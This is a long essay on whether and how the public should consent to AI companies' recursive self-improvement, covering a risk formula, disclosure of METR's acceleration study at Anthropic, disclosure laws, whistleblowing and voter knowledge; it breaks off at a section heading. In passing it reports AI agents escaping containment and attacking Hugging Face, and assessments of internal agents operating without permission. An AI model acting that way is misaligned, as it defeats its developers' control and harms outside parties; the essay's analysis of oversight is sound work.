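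### What experts can estimate and citizens can judge

The work of deciding can be split. Suppose that a project has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, and otherwise brings a gain *B*. On average it is worth doing if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

This rearranges to

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If the loss would be 99 times as bad as the gain would be good, the highest acceptable risk is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The limit is 10% if the loss would be nine times as bad, and 0.1% if it would be 999 times as bad.

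Estimating *p* takes technical knowledge, but *B* and *L* depend on how much people value longer lives, their jobs, their independence and the survival of their society. Technical knowledge gives nobody special authority over those values. Hansson proposes a similar division of roles, in which experts investigate the facts and the options and leave the decision to others. Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, also objects to letting the most knowledgeable decide everything, even if they would decide well, because a people that never makes its own choices has no opportunity to achieve anything moral together.

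Citizens can also use the formula backwards. If they hear that the risk is 1%, they can ask whether the loss would be more than 99 times as bad as the gain would be good. The question is strange, but answering it doesn't require knowing how models work.

The split is less clear when people dispute *p*. Suppose experts put the risk at 0.1%, but a citizen thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that their analysis contains a basic mistake, in which case the risk is 10%. Her estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.09%. That is nearly 11 times the experts' figure and just over the 1% limit, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the experts are wrong. Hansson observes that experts often overlook this part of the risk. Citizens cannot leave the estimate entirely to experts, because they still have to judge how far to trust them.

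*B* and *L* are also totals, so they don't show who gains and who loses. Hansson describes a polluting factory that brings Sweden more economic benefit than harm to health, while its neighbours bear all the harm and receive little of the money. For someone who gets none of the gain, *B* is zero, and so is the highest risk worth accepting. In another of his cases, a factory has a gas leak. A repairman could fix it but would have a 90% chance of dying, or the factory could release the gas and expose 10,000 people to a 0.1% chance of death each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one person.

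A permanent loss causes a different problem, because averages are a good guide only when good and bad luck can even out over many gambles. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 to 300 a year, the law will save about 100 people a year. But as Hansson says, nothing evens out a nuclear war. Repetition makes a risk of extinction worse, since each turn of the self-improvement loop is a new gamble. If ten successive generations of models each carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, a public that approved each one separately would have accepted about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one catastrophe, without ever voting on that total risk.

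The formula also compares going ahead with never going ahead, though the usual alternative is to go ahead later. Suppose that waiting lowers the risk from *p* to *q* and that the delay itself costs *D*. Waiting is better if

(*p* − *q*) × (*B* + *L*) > *D*

Suppose the loss is 99 times the gain and a delay lowers the risk from 0.8% to 0.4%. The left side is then 0.4*B*. Starting at once would pass the 1% test, but waiting would be better unless the delay used up more than 40% of the gain. Amodei's statement that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger is in effect a claim about the size of *p* − *q*.

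### The people who lose by waiting

Delay also harms people who did not agree to it. If faster AI research brings cures forward, as Chan and colleagues expect, slow development would let some patients die whom fast development would have saved, without anyone having asked them. The symmetry objection is that if developers need everyone's consent to go ahead, governments would seem to need everyone's consent to hold them back. Hansson accepts much of this logic. When every option carries risk and everyone claims a right to avoid the risks that others prefer, asking for actual consent does little to settle which option to choose.

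Nozick thought a society could owe something to the people it restrains. It may forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, but it then has to compensate for the disadvantage, for example by helping with taxi fares. He argued for the state in the same way. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, the dominant protection agency may stop individuals from enforcing their own rights, because private enforcement endangers others, but it has to compensate them. AI developers would have a weak claim under this rule, because Nozick had in mind ordinary activities such as driving and did not think anyone deserved payment for no longer playing Russian roulette on other people. The waiting patients fall outside the rule because a pause would not forbid them to do anything. Still, the same sense of fairness suggests that a government that slows AI for safety should spend more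 on finding cures by other means.

One reply to the symmetry objection is that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them. This is persuasive when nobody has a cure to offer, but less so when a government stops a company that is close to having one. Another reply is that a society can end a delay but cannot undo an extinction. This is true, but the delay is also irreversible for patients who die during it.

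The objection is right that waiting also imposes harm on others, but it doesn't follow that the harms of waiting and of going ahead are equal. A woman with months to live might reasonably accept a 20% chance of death in exchange for a cure, because she has little to lose. In a medical trial she would take that chance alone, but with recursive self-improvement she would also be accepting it on her grandchildren's behalf.

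### The meaning of "strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, published a statement that makes public consent an explicit condition for developing superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The two conditions resemble the division of labour in the formula, in which scientists judge the danger and the public judges whether it is worth it.

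The signatories interpret their own statement differently. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that it only demanded adequate safety measures and was neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The wording allows both readings because the prohibition is conditional, and how long it lasts depends on how hard the conditions are to meet.

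The statement does not specify which public must agree, what share of it, or who does the counting. The institute released a poll with the statement, in which 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support that conclusion, because a person can want both strict rules and an American victory. It is reasonable evidence that public buy-in was missing in 2025, but it does not show what would count as buy-in.

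Some standards of consent are clearly too weak. People who use a chatbot have not agreed to whatever its maker does in the laboratory, so a company cannot count its millions of customers as consenting. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes a "social license", the informal acceptance an industry needs to operate, and treats opposition to data centres as a sign that AI companies are losing it. However, a lack of protest would be poor evidence of consent, because people do not protest against things they have never heard of. Asking a model to predict how everyone would vote would not be enough either. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves and that AI should not take them over. Consent seems to be one of those parts, because correctly predicting that someone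 would agree is different from her agreeing.

Ovadya and colleagues offer a more exact scale for how much power a public process has. At level 0, a company or government decides alone. At level 1, the public process informs the decision. At level 2, the public process makes a decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules set in advance, and at level 3 the decision is binding. At level 4, a binding process starts automatically when a condition agreed beforehand is met. At level 5, the public also controls when and how such processes take place.

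The statement requires at least level 3, because the second condition would have no effect if a government could hear the public's answer and lift the prohibition anyway. Level 4 would suit it best. A vote would follow once an independent scientific body found that the first condition had been met, so voters would know the experts' conclusion before deciding. Lawmakers would need to set the question and the required majority beforehand, and someone other than the developers or the campaigners would have to run the vote. Even then, a majority of Americans could not consent on behalf of the rest of the world.

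The statement also covers only the development of superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Before reaching that point, a company could automate most of its research and run many rounds of self-improvement without asking for anyone's consent.

### The case against democratising AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people more deeply in more decisions about AI. He argues that the call to do so has weak foundations because it does not answer any real need for legitimacy. This is plausible for most choices that AI companies make, such as the tone of a chatbot. It is much less plausible for a decision that could kill people who never used the product, since, according to Nozick, Scanlon and Hansson, anyone who exposes others to danger has to justify it to them.

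Himmelreich also considers new forms of participation redundant, because governments already have ways to regulate technology. The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that they do, but governments have so far mostly let the companies set the pace of their own research.

Himmelreich also objects that participation takes time and money, which he argues leads to injustices of its own. This is plausible, since people with two jobs have fewer free evenings for public meetings than people with none. The objection is strongest against consulting the public about everything. Consulting it on a few large decisions about pacing would take much less time and money, and organisers can pay the people who take part.

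He also warns that popular participation is morally short-sighted and creates oversights. Dickens (2026) describes one in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, where he argues that free societies have done little for farmed animals, which cannot assert any rights, and may do just as little for digital minds. Majorities can also mistreat minorities. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley criticises the kind of democracy in which the majority's values shape the whole of society and everyone else has to go along. This is a good reason not to let a majority decide what everyone's AI may say, but a weaker reason to keep the public out of decisions about a shared danger, because some people will have to live with others' choices no matter who decides. Dickens shares Masley's worry, yet he wishes that people could vote on whether companies may build unsafe, recursively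 self-improving superintelligence.

Finally, Himmelreich doubts that participation is the right remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply that a fair procedure has value apart from its results, because listening to the people whose lives a decision shapes is part of treating them as equals and not dominating them. They cite an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make participants think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups left it unchanged. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may simply have discovered that the algorithm had already found the best division. An experiment on dividing goods is also weak evidence of how people would feel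 after losing a vote on a risk to their lives.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but they regard eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions. Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, rather than leave AI to the companies or ask citizens to take part directly. For recursive self-improvement, this might mean an agency, controlled by elected politicians, with the power to delay a model. Its officials would still have to weigh how bad a catastrophe would be against the benefits of going ahead, either by making that judgement themselves or by asking the public.

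## What the public can find out

Whether an agency or the public makes that judgement, somebody has to know how fast AI is improving AI. Nearly all the evidence comes from inside a few companies. Chan and Huamani pointed out in November that AI companies have supplied most of what people know about the technology and its risks. A measurement passes through a company's report, sometimes an outside evaluator or a regulator, and then a journalist before it reaches voters, and information can be lost at each stage.

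### What companies measure and what they publish

A company first chooses what to measure. Anthropic's best-known figures from June cover the code its engineers merge and its researchers' own estimates of their output, but they do not measure how fast the models improve. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer research output from code output. He calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves, under each of several standard economic models. Some of his colleagues disagree.

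Staff surveys are no easier to interpret. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research asks for basic facts about one such survey, including what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) similarly complained that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report had too few respondents and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had also drawn on internal tests and on monitoring for signs of acceleration, but readers got only summaries of these, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

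The next risk report, in August, was 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful for it because it contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic had no duty to disclose. His gratitude depended on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace, and left out important uncertainty about that estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) passed the claim on to investors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR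 calculated from the private data that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because the company suspected its estimate was too high. But its threshold for automated research is also two, so "not yet" suggested that the threshold had not been reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

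### What METR saw and how it reached its estimate

METR's main study ran from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and the researchers held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR called its access unprecedented. The researchers saw the scores of unreleased models, figures on each stage of training and forecasts for a model that did not exist yet.

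The published calculation uses an index, developed by Epoch AI, that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes its internal models. METR found that the best score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. When METR varied its method, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would make the comparison misleading. METR settled on about two, said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it, and limited the claim to well-specified tasks.

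METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI would account for an increase equal to 80% of the original pace, and other causes for the remaining 20%. AI's share matters most for recursive self-improvement, and METR was substantially uncertain about it.

Outsiders could not have done this calculation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. But the acceleration came from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so it was little evidence of AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress has kept its old pace apart from one jump, but this argument fails once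 the internal models are included.

### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. A table lists which important evidence they could and could not discuss, though they could not describe some of the gaps clearly without revealing what was missing.

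According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. Experts disagree about whether self-improvement will keep accelerating largely because they disagree about bottlenecks, so this is a serious loss. The public is also left with a weaker argument than METR had, since a reader who is unimpressed by a range of 1.1 to 2.9 cannot see the evidence that METR found more persuasive. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is some reason to believe that the hidden evidence was strong. Publishing it might not have settled the matter, however, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it.

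Companies have been more open about other subjects. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger that AI agents inside the companies might start operating without permission. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, the four companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions. Companies seem to find speed harder to discuss openly than danger, probably because rivals can use information about speed.

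The press then shortened METR's findings further. Chan and Huamani's story for AP opened with the doubling and mentioned well-specified tasks only further down. A careful reader could still learn a lot from the public text. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the full version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she compared the published report with Anthropic's published policy and concluded on November 6 that the company had crossed its threshold. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had.

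### Whether the secrecy is justified

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the whole report. The company refused on December 4 in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the information was highly sensitive commercially and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

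Anthropic's argument for withholding the missing pages has merit. If they explain which research tasks Claude does best and how the company divides its computing power among them, a competitor could copy in weeks what took Anthropic months to work out. Publishing the pages would then teach citizens more about the race but also speed it up, and citizens would bear the added risk.

The danger of helping rivals is a better reason to withhold methods than to withhold results. A rival gains much more from learning how Anthropic doubled its pace than from learning that it did. The result alone helps a little, because it shows competitors that automated research is worth spending on, but Anthropic had been advertising that since June. The danger also can't explain the wording of the August report, since knowing that a ratio is 1.97 doesn't help anyone train a better model.

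The reason also does not apply to readers who keep the information confidential. Byrne (2026) made this argument within hours, in a reply under the same title, and asked to receive a copy on those terms by December 11. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

The biggest weakness in Anthropic's case is that it judged its own redactions. It benefits commercially from secrecy, and it was two weeks away from selling shares when METR published. Every deletion may have been necessary, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell, and METR has not publicly said whether each one was.

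### Ways to share the evidence

One solution is to publish measures that show how fast AI self-improvement is going without revealing the methods behind it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report a standard set of these measures to officials and auditors. Some would indicate whether an intelligence explosion had begun, such as the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Others concern oversight, including who decides to give a new model more of the research, how people supervise it, and what has gone wrong. A standard set would also stop each company from choosing the numbers that suit it.

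The most useful measure, which economists call *r* or the returns to research effort, may be the hardest to share. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total effort put into improving it doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software amounts to a larger workforce. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the workforce, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress gradually fades. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. To improve these estimates, researchers would need to know how companies split their spending among human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers. That information would also be valuable to competitors, but an auditor could collect the figures from every company and publish only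 the resulting range for *r*.

Embedded evaluators could check such numbers at their source. Under Amodei's plan, they would examine the training process as well as finished models, report incidents, and verify that companies keep their safety commitments. Whether the public would learn anything from them depends on who controls publication of their findings. Chan and colleagues mention two precedents: the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants and the examiners the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency sends into banks. The nuclear regulator publishes most of its inspection reports, but bank examination results are confidential by law. Evaluators on the bank model, which Amodei cites, might make companies more careful without telling voters anything new.

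A contract could instead let evaluators publish all their findings unless an independent arbiter agrees that a passage would help competitors. It could also set an expiry date for each redaction, since technical secrets lose their value as rivals catch up. But when a year brings two years' worth of progress, evidence published a year late is of little use to someone deciding about the pace now.

Much of what the public can find out currently depends on METR. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, but no study of research acceleration at any other company. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has money to do more. It has also had two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed its servers. METR believes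 they obtained nothing sensitive, but any organisation that holds several companies' secrets will attract spies. Letting a second team examine the same evidence would add to that risk, but it would also give the public an independent check on METR's interpretation, which it now lacks.

Legislators could read the evidence in private, as Byrne proposes. A British committee would struggle to compel an American company to hand over a document, but Congress has stronger powers. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. However, a legislator who learns something alarming in a secret briefing cannot tell voters what it is. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to find out how their government interpreted the Patriot Act, a law on surveillance. He was not free to explain why, and most Americans found out only in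 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked classified documents.

Members of a citizens' panel could receive the same briefing, as jurors in some trials hear evidence behind closed doors. A hundred people chosen by lottery would find it harder to keep a secret than a dozen legislators, and companies would have more reason to object. Instead, the members could write questions and choose an expert to read the full report and answer each one with a yes, a no or a range. They would still have to trust the expert's answers, but they would have chosen the expert themselves, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

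### What the law requires

Disclosure laws cover models that a company uses only internally, but mostly in ways the public never sees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. If they redact a published document to protect trade secrets, they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

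Companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This provision comes closest to covering recursive self-improvement, but the state's public records law does not apply to the summaries. Companies also have to report only on risk, not on the pace of self-improvement, so a company could comply in full without telling anyone how much of its research AI does. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the Act will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

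New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and sets up an office to oversee the companies.

Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and detailed reports on their most capable models, while the public gets summaries at most. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. Its preamble excludes a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect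 people's rights. A company could argue that this excludes a model it uses only for research, though the Commission could answer that the research is essential to the company's next product.

Chan and colleagues conclude that existing rules either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. No US law required Anthropic to give METR access.

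Government testing adds little to what the public can find out. The voluntary framework in President Trump's June order covers models that companies are about to release, not those they use only internally. The British government's AI Security Institute relies on companies to submit their models voluntarily. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. In the letter to Byrne, White nevertheless wrote that the company greatly values its work with the institute.

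### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees who see Anthropic's full risk reports are well placed to notice a gap like the one in August. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

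These protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out many of the engineers who know how fast the work is going. They cover reports to officials and managers but not to newspapers. Someone who leaked the missing pages of METR's report would probably have no protection under the Act, because rapid progress is neither illegal nor, by itself, a specific danger.

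Anthropic's staff gained another way to report misconduct when the company sold shares, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled shareholders. An employee who knew that the company had lied to investors about the pace of its research could go to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This would not help if the company had described the pace honestly but withheld the evidence. The European Union's general whistleblowing rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but most frontier research takes place in the United States.

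Contracts can affect what the public finds out as much as statutes can. Until journalists exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It then dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

### What a citizen could learn in December 2026

Someone with the time to read everything public in the first week of December could learn:

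- that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, though the true figure might be 1.3 or 3;
- that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and that Anthropic broadly agreed with its conclusions;
- how much of some kinds of research work AI did at Anthropic and OpenAI, by the companies' own count;
- that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, and the reason it gave.

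The same person could not learn:

- what that evidence was, or whether a second group of experts would interpret it as METR did;
- which bottlenecks, if any, Anthropic expected to slow its research down;
- whether an outside evaluator would find the same acceleration at OpenAI, Google, Meta or the Chinese developers;
- how far the models inside the companies were ahead of the ones on sale;
- what companies had told California about the risks of using their models internally.

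## How people judge technologies they know little about

Few voters will read METR's reports or a 186-page risk assessment, however much the companies publish. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) argued that most citizens have good reason not to study politics, which political scientists call rational ignorance. If he was right, the public will often make choices about AI without understanding the evidence, and whether those choices are sound will depend on whether people can choose sensibly without knowing much.

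### Why learning does not pay

Learning about politics takes time, even when the information is free. The expected benefit to a voter is the value to her of the better side winning, multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the result. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin put that chance at about 1 in 60 million for the average American voter in the 2008 presidential election. If having the better president were worth $100,000 to her, learning which candidate was better would be worth about a sixth of a cent.

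Everyone would gain if voters were well informed, because governments would have to serve them. But each person gets that benefit whether or not she studies the issues herself, so she leaves the studying to others. Downs makes exceptions for people who enjoy politics, expect a very close result, or want to influence other voters or the government. AI companies belong to the last group. A law on pacing could cost a frontier developer billions of dollars, so the developer will pay people to read every clause. Such persuaders pass on only the facts that help their side, so they can mislead an uninformed public without lying.

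This theory assumes that voters count only the benefits to themselves. Someone who cares about other people has more reason to learn. If the right choice were worth $1,000 to each of 330 million Americans, a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding it would be worth $5,500, which justifies a few evenings of reading. The figure would be larger for a danger that eight billion people share. But high stakes don't seem to lead people to learn much. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* documents widespread ignorance in the 2000 US presidential election, even though one might have expected such a close and controversial contest to make voters learn more.

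### When a crowd knows more than its members

Ignorance would do less harm if voters' mistakes cancelled out. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out conditions under which they do. Suppose people vote on two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the votes are independent, so one voter being right doesn't change another's chance of being right. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

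Take 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, so its chance of being right is

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. The sum is about 84%. With 1,001 voters it is 99.9%. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the same arithmetic makes a majority of 101 wrong about 84% of the time, and adding voters makes matters worse.

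Real votes are rarely independent. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, voters who rely on the same evidence still go wrong together. Suppose the evidence is sound three times in four, and each voter is then right 60% of the time. The rest of the time it is misleading, and each voter is right only 40% of the time. Each voter is still right 55% of the time on average, but a majority vote among 101 people is right about 74% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if their votes were independent. Adding more voters can't raise that above 75%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for such shared influences, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

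Voters' reliance on the same evidence is a serious problem for a vote on AI self-improvement, because nearly all of that evidence comes from a few companies. If the pages that Anthropic removed from METR's report supported the opposite conclusion from the published ones, millions of voters would make the same mistake. Discussion among voters would not correct it, since none of them would have seen the missing pages.

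Condorcet's theorem also requires a question whose correct answer does not depend on the vote. Whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run is such a question, but whether losing control of AI would be more than 99 times as bad as the gains would be good may not be, because philosophers dispute whether value judgements can be correct at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes vague questions as a bigger difficulty. One voter might think a referendum on "slowing AI down" is about what is safest, while another might think it is about what would make the country richest. The theorem therefore best supports public judgement on technical facts, but those are the questions on which voters are least likely to be right more than half the time.

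### Voting by cues

People can also rely on the judgement of someone better informed. In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing measures about car insurance. Insurers backed two, and trial lawyers, a dissident insurer and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader each backed one. The industry's $60 million campaign was the most expensive in the state's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. Some of the money went through groups that looked like consumer organisations. Only Nader's measure passed, with 51.1% of the vote (Los Angeles Times, *State Election Returns*).

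In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) used an exit poll to test whether voters needed to know what was in five insurance ballot measures. He asked them what the measures would do, such as which would give discounts to good drivers, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters who also knew it, with gaps of less than 2.5 percentage points on all five measures. For poorly informed voters who did not know the industry's position, the gaps were 8 to 49 points.

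However, the scoring was generous. A blank answer earned credit whenever the correct answer was no, so someone guessing at random had about an even chance of counting as well informed. With a stricter score, the gaps are 3 to 8 points for people who knew the industry's position and 11 to 36 for those who did not. The cue still seems to help, but by less. People who had noticed the insurers' position may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as following the campaign more closely.

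A more worrying result came from a 2008 measure that would have required California's utilities to generate half of their power from renewable sources by 2025. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 voters outside polling stations in San Diego. Voters who knew that the utilities opposed the measure again made much the same choices as voters who knew basic facts about it. Most voters in every group voted in line with their own views on energy policy, but neither of these two groups did so better than uninformed voters. Voting like an informed person, which is what Lupia had measured, may therefore not mean voting any better. However, 72% of respondents over 25 had a degree, twice the city's share, so the result may not hold for the wider public.

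Cues can also mislead. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* argues that shortcuts cannot make up for voters' ignorance and sometimes make it worse. Lupia (1991) showed in his doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, that rational voters without credible cues can choose the outcome they like least, which gives wealthy interests a chance to manipulate the result.

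To find out when people follow advice, Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins paid volunteers a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser, who might or might not know how the coin had landed, recommended heads or tails. Some advisers earned money when the volunteer was right and others when the volunteer was wrong. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004) explains the theory behind the experiment: people follow an adviser they believe to be knowledgeable and on their side, and they choose well only if that belief is correct. If they cannot tell whether an adviser meets those conditions, a penalty for lying or a good chance that somebody will check the advice can substitute for trust.

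### Dread and unfamiliarity

People form an impression of how dangerous a technology is even when they have no adviser to follow. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both ranked nuclear power first. A panel of 15 risk experts ranked it 20th and cars first. Only the experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year.

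The researchers then had people rate a longer list of hazards on 18 qualities, such as how new each hazard was and whether people chose to run the risk. Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that most of these qualities reduced to two dimensions. One was dread, which combined horror, lack of control, potential for catastrophe and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, invisible, slow to do harm or poorly understood by science. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it.

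The public has some good reasons to judge risks differently from the experts. Annual deaths are a poor measure of a danger that has not yet killed anyone but might kill millions, and Hansson and Scanlon would both insist that it matters who bears the risk and who benefits. Slovic also explained that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had such large effects, although it killed nobody at the time, because people took it as a sign that the industry did not understand its own technology. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was a similar signal, since the direct damage mattered less than the evidence that OpenAI could not contain its own models.

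The two dimensions explain why people on average fear one hazard more than another much better than they explain why one person fears a hazard more than someone else does. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued that the theory looked stronger than it was because researchers had averaged many people's answers, and that it explained only about a fifth of the variation among individuals. Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber nonetheless found broadly the same two dimensions in the average ratings when they repeated the original study nearly four decades later.

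In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues found that many people who were told a technology had large benefits also judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing new about the risk. They seemed to rely on a general feeling of liking or disliking the technology. This may make it harder for citizens to take a risk estimate from experts and then weigh it against the benefits. A company could also lower the public's estimate of the danger by talking only about cures.

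Full recursive self-improvement should score high on both dimensions among people who have heard the experts' warnings, since it would be new, hard to observe and possibly uncontrollable, while a chatbot that helps with homework should score low on both. Many people have probably encountered AI only in familiar forms like the chatbot, so a poll about "AI" could get very different answers from a poll about AI that builds its successors.

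### When information divides people

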